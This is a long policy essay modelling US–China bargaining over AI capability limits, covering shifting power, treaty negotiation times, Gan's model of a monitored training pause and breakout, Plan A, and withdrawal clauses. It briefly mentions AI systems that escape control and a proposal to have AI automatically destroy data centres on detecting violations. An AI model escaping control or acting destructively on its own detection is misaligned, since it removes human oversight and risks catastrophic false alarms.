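The gap could also widen if the leader's own AI speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models at Anthropic, one of the main American developers, were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how long the acceleration will last. The acceleration would increase the American lead only if Chinese developers could neither get similar help from their own models nor copy the results.

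Faster progress may also bring dangerous systems sooner, making each further month of racing riskier. A quick agreement would then be more valuable to both states, whichever is gaining ground.

### Why a shift need not delay a deal

A state that is getting stronger can expect better terms later, which looks like a reason to stall. Suppose that a deal signed today would give the leader 60 and the follower 40, out of a stake of 100. In a month the follower will be stronger and could get 42. Another month of racing costs each side 0.5 and carries a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to divide. Waiting is then worth:

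- follower: 0.99 × 42 − 0.5 = 41.08
- leader: 0.99 × 58 − 0.5 = 56.92

The follower will refuse 40 today. But the shift that makes the follower willing to wait also gives the leader a reason to settle soon, and the leader can improve its offer. Together they expect 98 if they wait and can divide 100 now, so a deal today gives them 2 more to share. Any deal that gives the follower between 41.08 and 43.08 is better for both than another month of racing. The shift therefore changes the terms of the deal but gives the two sides no reason to delay it.

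The size of the shift doesn't change this result. If the follower's share were going to jump from 40 to 50 within the month, waiting would be worth 49 to each side, still 98 in total. A deal today would have 2 to spare because it avoids combined racing costs of 1 and an expected loss of 1 from catastrophe. If the monthly risk of catastrophe rose to 3 percent, the deal would have 4 to spare.

The example assumes that the limit works from the day of signing and that the two governments agree about how their strength will change. Either assumption could be wrong in real talks.

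### When a limit comes too late

Before a limit takes effect, negotiators have to settle the terms, legislatures may have to approve them, and inspectors need time to set up. If the states' relative strength keeps shifting in the meantime, the declining state may decide that waiting is too risky.

Powell's condition gives the deadline for a limit to take effect. When conflict destroys a fifth of the stake, a very patient leader prefers to act now if the follower's chance of prevailing will rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the follower gains 2 points a month, that takes 12.5 months. With a stake of 100, the leader can lock in 48 by acting now. After t months the follower can lock in 32 + 1.6t, which leaves at most 68 − 1.6t for the leader, and this falls to 48 when t is 12.5. A limit that freezes relative strength before then leaves room for a deal. If the leader knows that the limit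 will come later, it does better to act at once.

| Follower's gain per month | Deadline if conflict destroys 5% | If it destroys 20% | If it destroys 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.3 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 2 points | 2.6 months | 12.5 months | 17 months |
| 5 points | 1.1 months | 5 months | 6.7 months |

These figures ignore discounting, which would give the two sides somewhat more time. If both discount the future at 10 percent a year and the follower gives up all its benefits until the limit starts, the deadline moves from 12.5 months to 17 or 18 months. No government would offer that much, so the actual extension is probably small.

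Meeting more often doesn't help. If the negotiators met every week instead of every month, the follower would gain only about half a point between meetings, far too little to satisfy Powell's one-step condition. But the follower would also have only a week's benefits to hand over each time, and it would still gain 24 points over the year.

Krainin (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause a preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. Suppose, for example, that the follower's chance stays at 0.4 for a year and then rises by 3 points a month for ten months. The leader has no reason to act during the first year, because it can benefit from peace and still lock in 48 just before the rise begins. A calm year is therefore weak evidence that the two states have plenty of time.

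In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) give a different account of the standard theory, in which a shift in strength causes trouble only if it is over before the states can negotiate. Otherwise the states can adjust step by step, as in Fearon's salami tactics. The disagreement seems to depend on what drives the shift. In Fearon's model, only the concessions themselves shift strength. That describes chip exports fairly well, but not research discoveries that continue whatever the diplomats agree, where the small steps can add up to a breakdown.

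Leventoğlu and Slantchev also show that even a large and rapid shift isn't enough to cause a war. In their model, peace fails when states can't credibly threaten to harm an attacker enough to deter a surprise attack. A leader that expects a long and ruinous conflict may therefore let the 12.5 months pass without acting, as the doubts about attacking a nuclear power suggest.

### Waiting to be proved right

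Two governments may each expect to gain bargaining power by waiting. Suppose the follower expects its share to rise from 40 to 42 within a month, while the leader expects its share to rise from 60 to 61. Waiting is then worth 41.08 to the follower and 59.89 to the leader, a total of almost 101, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. A month's delay becomes attractive when the two expected shares add up to more than about 102. For a year's delay, they would have to add up to about 126, because the costs and risks of racing accumulate.

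Overconfident governments can still sign an agreement. The economist Muhamet Yildiz proved in an earlier article that two sides who remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately. Once each side knows that the other won't change its mind, neither gains by waiting. The follower in the example can't expect to sign at 42 next month if the leader will still be insisting on 61.

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) argues that bargainers delay because they hope to persuade the other side. A government that believes it is gaining expects that events will soon make this obvious and that its rival will then accept its terms. The rival expects the same in reverse, so both wait, even though neither has private information.

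In his model, chance picks one side in each round to make an offer, and a side's bargaining power is its probability of being picked. The two sides start with different beliefs about this probability and update them as they see who gets picked. Optimism, y, is the amount by which the chances that the two sides give themselves add up to more than 1. After t rounds it is

y_t = y_0 × n/(n + t),

where n measures how firmly they held their beliefs at the start. The two sides are sure to agree once optimism will fall by less than (1 − δ)/δ from one round to the next, and may agree slightly earlier.

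Suppose the rounds are monthly and δ is 0.99. Each side at first gives itself a 75 percent chance of being picked, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on eight earlier rounds. By Yildiz's formulas, they will reach a deal after nine months. Their estimates will still add up to 124 percent, so they will be far from agreeing about their strength, but neither will expect to learn enough in another month to make up for the value lost by waiting. If their initial beliefs were ten times as firm, they would agree at once.

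In an AI race, then, a lasting disagreement about who is ahead may harm talks less than the expectation of decisive news. If both governments think the next generation of models will settle who is ahead, they have a reason to wait for it before agreeing to limits.

Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, examine bargaining power that changes only with important events, such as elections. Optimistic parties tend to wait for an event after which the balance of power will last. In one example, two people divide a dollar, and each expects to have three quarters of the bargaining power from some later date onwards. If a dollar on that date is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today, each expects to get more than half by waiting, so they can't agree now.

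The same can happen with the surplus of 20 in the worked example. Each state expects to get 15 of it once the balance has settled. If waiting a year reduces the value of any gain by 10 percent, each wants at least 13.5 to settle now. Together they want 27, which is more than the 20 available. They would settle immediately if they expected the race to destroy more than a third of the surplus during that year.

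The evidence for this effect comes mostly from domestic politics. Simsek and Yildiz cite a count showing that between 1947 and 1990 the US Congress passed 25 percent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. They also predict more gridlock before elections in which the president can't run again. The data show a difference in that direction, but it isn't statistically significant. Bargaining between legislators over taxes is only loosely comparable to bargaining between nuclear powers, although a presidential election could change the American position on AI too.

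Waiting for AI research to be automated is more worrying. Whoever leads at that point might stay ahead for good, so the balance would become durable in the model's sense. Two states that were each optimistic about leading would then postpone their deal until one of them had little reason to offer anything.

Some signs suggest that each side expects to gain. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). Seven weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The two claims use different measures and could both be true. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its optimism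 may be meant for readers and not reflect what Chinese negotiators believe.

*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, reports that some people in Washington want stricter controls on China first, so that the United States will feel more comfortable about slowing down later. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has similarly argued that democracies need the largest possible lead to slow down safely. This resembles waiting for a durable advantage, but with no natural end. But Qian traces the position in Washington to anxiety that China is catching up, which is hard to classify as optimism. In the models, a government that really expected to lose ground should want to sign sooner.

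### Treaties and time horizons

The main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow give a rough idea of how long a capability limit might take to negotiate. The table shows how many times AI time horizons would double, at METR's current rate, in the time that three of those agreements took.

| Agreement | Talks opened | Signed | Entered into force | Months from opening to force | Doublings in that time |
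|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 34.5 | 9.6 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 78 | 22 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

None of the three negotiations (SALT I, INF and New START) would have met a deadline of 12.5 months. New START came closest, but its negotiators could reuse many of the definitions and inspection rules of the 1991 START treaty. A first AI agreement would have no such model, so SALT I is the better guide. The length of the INF talks includes a break of more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983.

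Three successful treaties are a small and selective sample, and not every agreement has been so slow. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated their ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. They could do this because they had learned from earlier failed talks which part they could accept. Much of the time that treaties take goes into political disagreement rather than drafting, and governments can move quickly once they want the same thing.

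If METR's trend continued for the 20.5 months that New START took, time horizons would grow about fiftyfold. The estimated doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The estimate may still be biased, because METR may have used more skilled people to set the times for harder tasks.

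How well the trend describes everyday work is less clear. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real ones because a machine must be able to grade the answers. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real tasks that its models complete 80 percent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the table overstates how much AI changes during a negotiation. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, task length would still double nearly three times before a treaty as quick as New START took effect.

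The leader's deadline depends on the gap between it and its rival, so comparing treaties with time horizons tells us little about that deadline. Most estimates of the gap are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at six to nine.

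So the gap appears to change slowly while both sides advance very fast. Suppose it grew from seven months to nine over a year and, as a guess, that each extra month of lead added 3 percentage points to the leader's chance of prevailing. The leader would gain half a point a month, and the follower would have about 50 months before Powell's condition was met and it had a reason to act, which is long enough to negotiate another SALT I. On these numbers, the growing danger of the systems is a better reason to hurry than the current rate at which the gap is changing. This could change quickly if only one state had automated AI research.

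### Freezing the race during talks

An interim freeze is the most direct way to gain time. If a rough freeze on new data centres cut the follower's gains from 2 points a month to half a point, the deadline in the worked example would move from 12.5 months to 50. The two sides could start by limiting what they can see from satellites and leave finer limits for later.

A freeze also makes it easier to prolong the talks. In Fearon's war of attrition model, states hold out longer when waiting harms them less, and a leading state that stops racing gives up the pressure that would win it better terms. This may be worthwhile, since the same pressure carries a risk of catastrophe. But a freeze needs an end date or some other reason for the negotiators to finish.

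The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a mixed precedent for a freeze on AI training. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing soon after talks on a ban opened in Geneva, and the pause lasted nearly three years without producing a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a large series that it had clearly prepared beforehand. A training freeze could end the same way if one side used it to prepare for resuming.

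In a more modest version, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe SALT I's limits from the day they signed, without waiting for final approval at home. New START's negotiators finished in 11 months, and ratification took most of the remaining time before the treaty took effect. Observing its limits from signing would therefore have been enough to meet the leader's deadline of 12.5 months.

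Dodge and Hochberg's worry that a pause would let China catch up applies to an interim freeze as well. ChinaTalk suggests the loss would be smaller than it looks, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, through distillation and copying methods that have already worked. Without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would go roughly six months longer without new ones to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

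These estimates rest on little evidence about how much distillation contributes. They also become less reassuring the longer a freeze lasts, because a follower that has caught up with the last published American model can keep advancing with its own researchers and chips. The argument is still fairly persuasive for a freeze of a few months. If it is right, Washington could offer a short freeze before Beijing had agreed to one.

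### Terms that adjust

The terms of a deal could also change as relative strength changes. Suppose the states sign a deal that gives the follower a fixed share of 42, but the limit does not fully hold and the follower keeps gaining 2 points a month. After a little more than six months, it could lock in more than 42 by force, so it would demand a new deal. A clause that raised its share by 1.6 a month from then on would spare both sides that crisis.

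But the clause wouldn't help the leader much, because it only formalizes what the follower could extract anyway. After 12.5 months, the leader would still be getting less than it could have secured at the start. To protect the leader, the agreement would have to adjust the limit itself, for example by lowering the follower's ceiling on computing power whenever the gap narrowed. The follower might accept this because, as Chadefaux argues, restraining its own growth removes the leader's reason to act.

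Either kind of clause needs a measure of capability that both sides accept. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by TheZvi, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wants developers to use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. One advantage of perplexity is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power.

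But perplexity measures progress only in the first stage of training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the improvement in that time came from later stages. A treaty that adjusted its ceilings by perplexity would have missed most of that improvement. Perplexity scores also depend on how each developer splits text into units and which text it tests on, so American and Chinese scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

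### Agreeing in advance

States can also negotiate a limit now and have it take effect when a specified event happens, such as a model reaching a certain time horizon. They would then finish the slow work of drafting and ratification before the limit became urgent. AI Futures Project's Plan A has a similar structure.

Mutual optimism can make an advance deal easier to reach. If the terms favour whichever state has gained ground by the time the limit starts, and each expects to be that state, both may prefer the deal to an even split today. But such terms would reward them for racing harder until then, with the risks that involves. Fixing each state's share in advance avoids this reward but brings back the argument over how much each should get.

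The deal must also still be worth keeping when the pause is due to begin. A follower that has become much stronger by then can demand better terms, whatever it signed earlier, so the leader still has the same 12.5 months. Plan A's six-year gap between signing and pausing would be safe only if other measures kept relative strength fairly stable.

Measurement error also makes it hard to time a limit. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time is robust, but that a systematic error in the human task times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of progress, a limit tied to a particular time horizon might therefore start more than four months too early or too late. That is a range of more than eight months, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. A fixed starting date would avoid this problem, but negotiators would have to guess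 how capable AI will be by then.

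## How long a signed limit can hold as computing power grows

A limit that both states want can still be too strict to last. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Both can gain by competing less, but a "war constraint" limits how far they can go.

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) shows how such a constraint can arise. In its model, two equal states can each add one unit of weapons per period, and an attacker wins if it has at least k times as many units as its victim. When both have very few weapons, one of them can double its force before the other reacts, and then attack. So both build up to the first level at which adding one unit unanswered would not be enough to win. That level is the smallest whole number above 1/(k − 1). Each state needs one unit if an attacker needs a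 three-to-one advantage, three units at 1.5 to one, and eleven at 1.1 to one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe 2024) likewise finds that states can keep the peace with few arms when defence has a large advantage.

The same arithmetic sets a minimum for an AI limit, which better inspections can lower. Suppose that two states cap their advanced chips at the same number, that either could secretly add a million before the other noticed, and that a lead of 1.5 to one would be decisive. The cap then has to be above two million chips each. If inspectors could detect a hidden stock once it reached 100,000 chips, a cap just above 200,000 would be enough.

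Strict limits are in one respect safer for chips than for tanks, because a state can attack with a new tank immediately but needs months to turn extra chips into a decisive AI system. It needs longer still if it has few chips or starts from weak models. A low ceiling on chips therefore gives the other side more time to respond to a breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit), although it also makes a hidden stock larger relative to the permitted one.

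### Gan's model of a pause

Gan works out how much time a state needs for this and how that time changes during a pause. At each review, the two states agree on how much monitoring to pay for. Each then either keeps to the pause or secretly advances.

Gan values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at another 4, which the two states share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives each state four possible payoffs:

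- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- a successful breakout: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitoring reveals a breakout in time, the other state can restart its own programme. Its threat to do so is credible because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for waiting. The cheater then also gets 1.0.

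The time available for this is the response window, w, the number of months before a breakout becomes decisive. Monitoring produces evidence of a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, so a breakout escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which works out as mw ≥ 0.383. With a window of 12 months, this takes about 0.032 findings a month. That is very light monitoring. On average it would take 31 months to expose a violation, and the chance of exposing one within the window is only 32 percent. It is enough because a successful cheater gains 0.7 over cooperating, while one who gets caught loses 1.5.

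Monitoring costs each state 27m. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither state will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. That much monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long. With a shorter window, more monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both states would rather race than pay for it.

### Why the window shrinks

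Gan's follower is six months behind when the pause begins, yet it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The reason is that it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, such as copying the leader's published methods, and has less left to copy as it gets closer. If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, and the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, catching up takes

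(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times as long as the original lead, at constant research speeds. When u is 4, the factor is about 2. A follower that copies nothing catches up in exactly the length of the lead.

During the pause, neither side's models improve, so the visible gap stays the same. But both sides keep installing chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. After two years, a state has 16 times as much computing power and can do its own research four times as fast. A follower that cheats then starts as far behind as it would have on the first day, but closes the gap in less than half the time.

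| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | no |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two states can no longer support the pause. This is a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes, except that the growing strength is latent, so a government that watched only the gap between the two states' best models would see no change.

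### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

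After month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, too little time remains for a cheating follower to catch up, so the 31.8 months do not mark a breakdown.

In matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much as the leader, and each can check that the other does so. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause by 32 percent. In the example, that lowers the risk from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. This looks like one of the cheaper ways to prolong a pause, as long as checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than about a quarter.

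Closely matched rivals can sustain a pause for less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original price the states would never agree to a pause. At half the price, they could begin one but sustain it for only about five months.

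If the two are equal in capability as well, a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once, so how long a pause can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan measures the lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no pause is possible. If it takes twelve months, a pause can last until month 12.4. If the cheater has to complete all 18 months of progress to AI that outperforms top human experts, a pause can last until month 22.8.

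The pause is also shorter if the leader would win a larger share of control in a race, because the follower then has less to gain from stopping. If the leader's share is 55 percent, the date falls to month 10.8. At 60 percent, which matches the odds in the worked example, it falls to month 2.9. By Gan's formulas, if the leader paid the follower 0.12 at the end of each review period, conditional on compliance, both states would gain equally from pausing in the 60 percent case, which would delay the date to about month 11.

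### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

The risks behind these payoffs are lower than those in the AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model. In that scenario, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a three-year pause. When the risk of racing is that high, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating.

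Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart the race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Until then, the states would need some other way to maintain the pause. After that, at the original monitoring cost, the pause can be sustained only until month 10.4. In the simple race models, greater danger made an agreement more valuable, but here it also weakens the threat that would enforce the agreement.

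A lower risk doesn't solve this. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from full-speed development to 25 percent, the threat is credible from the first day, but stopping the race saves less. The pause then becomes unsustainable almost at once, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

Even a short pause could be valuable, though. In the simulations, a 12-month pause that both sides observe lowers the risk from 80 percent to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. A third year lowers it by less than five more percentage points. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country instead continues until it finishes its own development, the risk is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause.

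### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the dates are very sensitive to them. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the window would have to be about 12.5 months long, and the pause could not begin. Governments that talk about AI as the key to world dominance may well value a breakout that highly.

The standard for deterrence is also low, since a state that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted to keep this chance below 10 percent would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times what either side in the example would pay for. Military planners might insist on something closer to the 10 percent standard, because they usually care about what a rival could do as well as what it has reason to do.

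Another weakness is that the model treats each review separately. At month 12, both states value the pause at 2.5, although they could work out that it will become unsupportable seven months later. If they expected a race to follow, they would value the pause less and might abandon it earlier. But repeated renewals would also let them make future cooperation conditional on good behaviour, which could make the pause last longer. Gan also leaves out renegotiation, so the states can't rewrite the terms as the window shrinks.

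Several other simplifications favour the agreement. In the model, evidence of cheating is always true and public, while real inspections produce false alarms and disputed findings. The model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets inspectors might learn about a country. Gan also holds the leader's ability to break out constant. If a breakout instead becomes decisive once the leader has made 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, growing computing power also shortens the follower's time to respond, and the date moves from 18.9 to 12.4.

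The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins something decisive as soon as it overtakes the leader's paused models. In Gan's own simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for all 36 months, yet the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it for a cyberattack before either side reached top-expert AI. If all that matters is who gets there first, a follower like this one has little reason to cheat, and the leader is the bigger worry.

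The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust than any of the dates. It follows from assuming that research speeds up with more chips and that chips accumulate during the pause. Doubling the length of the full-speed climb to 36 months moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

### Capping computing power

Limiting chip stocks could keep the window from shrinking. In Gan's equations, if computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, the catch-up time would stay above 6.89 months until about month 42, provided the pause was long enough. With no growth, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whatever the date, and the pause would not become harder to support over time.

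A cap also hurts the states that sign it, because they use chips to run the AI models they already have. In the example, each state could lose up to about 0.24 from a complete halt to growth, or a sixth of what it gains from pausing, and the two would still be willing to pay for the necessary monitoring. The loss would probably be larger than that if the existing models were already good enough to transform the economy.

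A cap is comparatively easy to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that states could cap their total data-centre computing power by tracking the chip supply chain, without any special devices on the chips. But doubling the efficiency of algorithms every year would shrink the window as fast as doubling the number of chips. A cap on chips stops the window from shrinking only if research into algorithms also stops, or if its results are useless without more chips.

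Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* proposes reversing the usual design, so that states ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less unused capacity for a cheater to exploit. It would also keep more options open, since states can add chips later if they need them but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already have.

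There are two serious drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than small, efficient ones that reason in a form people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall but leans towards starting with software.

### Plan A's five-year pause

AI Futures Project proposes Plan A to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes a five-year pause at the level of top human experts, much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that it would hold the growth of computing power to one doubling a year. At that rate, the window in Gan's example would still become too short to support the pause about a year and a half before the pause was due to end. Forethought cites a supplement to the plan in which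 computing power grows by between about 25 percent and 100 percent a year from 2034 onwards. In the middle of that range, the pause would be supportable for the full five years.

This is less reassuring than it looks because Gan's pause starts much earlier in AI development, when models can automate machine learning engineering but not all of science. Models that match top experts make research ten times as fast for the same computing power, so a breakout from Plan A's level could take much less time.

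Forethought estimates that under Plan A, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040 if it would have taken a year in 2030. This assumes that the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times as fast, as AI Futures Project estimates. Plan A would also require companies to publish their new algorithms, including any too dangerous to use, so a cheater could adopt years of forbidden improvements at once.

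Plan A would also make the two rivals more alike. According to Forethought, China's computing power would grow from a tenth of the United States' to more than half by 2040. Gan calculates how far behind a follower that relies entirely on its own research must be for a pause to begin. The minimum lag is 4.9 months if the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, 7.3 months if it has half, and 11.6 months if it has as much as the leader. Today's gap of about seven months would be enough if China had somewhat less than half of American computing power. Under Plan A, China would have more than that, and published algorithms would probably shrink its lag too, making the requirement harder to meet.

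Hidden chips are another concern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent untraced. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the official ones, but the official projects stop advancing during a pause. Gan's follower does its own research at a speed that would take about 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Together with what it copies, this is enough for it to overtake a paused leader within a year.

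The plan would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's computing power. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, destroying its data centres would lead to the loss of China's too, and both would have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. Each state would keep some older chips in storage, and most of these are American. Carrying out the punishment would therefore leave China further behind, with a tenth as much computing power as the United States instead of more than half.

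This is the same credibility problem as in Gan's high-risk case. Forethought suggests programming AI systems to destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the doubt about whether anyone would act, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of the world's physical economy.

### Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

A short pause is easier to sustain than a long one, since a cheater may not have time to catch up before the leader restarts. In Gan's example, a first pause of just under 12 months would protect the leader's position even if nobody detected cheating until the end. If both sides had complied, a second could last about 8.6 months, a third 6.5 and a fourth 5.1. The four pauses would total about 32 months. But cheating could still shrink the leader's advantage during each pause, and the two governments would have to renegotiate more and more often.

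Finke recommends a much longer fixed period of five years. The new organisation's conditions for loosening the limit would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea of settling the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states at first committed only to research. In an AI agreement, however, the restrictions would apply from the start.

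The long first term gives researchers time to learn what a safe restart would require, which is hard to specify today, but it postpones a difficult negotiation to a date when relative strength may have changed. Under Finke's terms the agreement ends unless the parties extend it, so a failed negotiation helps whichever state expects to do better in a race. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's pause can instead continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned how to make AI safe. That would favour the state that gains more from the limit and might discourage the other from signing.

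Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The clause is mainly meant for the case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave the clause out.

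A four-month notice period may be too long for the two main rivals. In Gan's example, by about month 33 of the pause, a follower could overtake the leader within four months. If the leader had to stay paused until the notice period ended, the follower could announce its withdrawal and immediately start cheating. The treaty should therefore release the other side as soon as one state gives notice, or at least as soon as there is evidence that the withdrawing state has resumed development. New START required three months' notice and the original START treaty required six, but a few months' head start matters much less with missiles that take years to build.

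Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members still don't recognise its departure. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without formally withdrawing. A treaty probably can't hold a state that is determined to leave, so a notice period is useful mainly because it warns the other side.

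### The advantage of cheating first

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a simple way to choose between agreements, which is to ask which one gives the first state to break it the smallest advantage. Its model sets the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of winning a race at W. A race ends in catastrophe with probability P, and the first defector otherwise wins with probability q. Losing is worth nothing, so neither side has a reason to defect if

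W × (1 − P) × q < 1.

If W is 1.5 and P is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. With the same W and P above a third, it is stable whatever that chance is. If W is 2 and P is 10 percent, the defector's chance has to stay below 56 percent, which is much harder to ensure.

The test also shows that inspectors must detect breakouts faster as the window shrinks. Suppose a breakout always wins if nobody answers it in time, and wins half the time if somebody does. To keep the defector's chance of winning below 74 percent, inspectors have to catch a breakout in time slightly more than half the time. With Gan's catch-up times, this requires about 0.06 findings a month at the start of the pause and 0.13 after two years.

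The report applies its test to two ways of enforcing an agreement. In one, states verify each other's compliance but keep full control of their own chips. In the other, the chips block forbidden computations, and no one can change the rules alone. A state that found a way around these built-in rules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. With verification alone, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the violation, so the first state to defect gains less. The report therefore predicts that agreements based on verification will be more stable in most cases.

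The paper makes an exception for a world in which a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. In April 2025 its authors did not find this plausible. If Forethought's figures are roughly right, a pause during which chip stocks grow quickly could create that situation. Unless the agreement also limits those stocks, verification might then be the better choice when the pause begins, and locked chips several years later.

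## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

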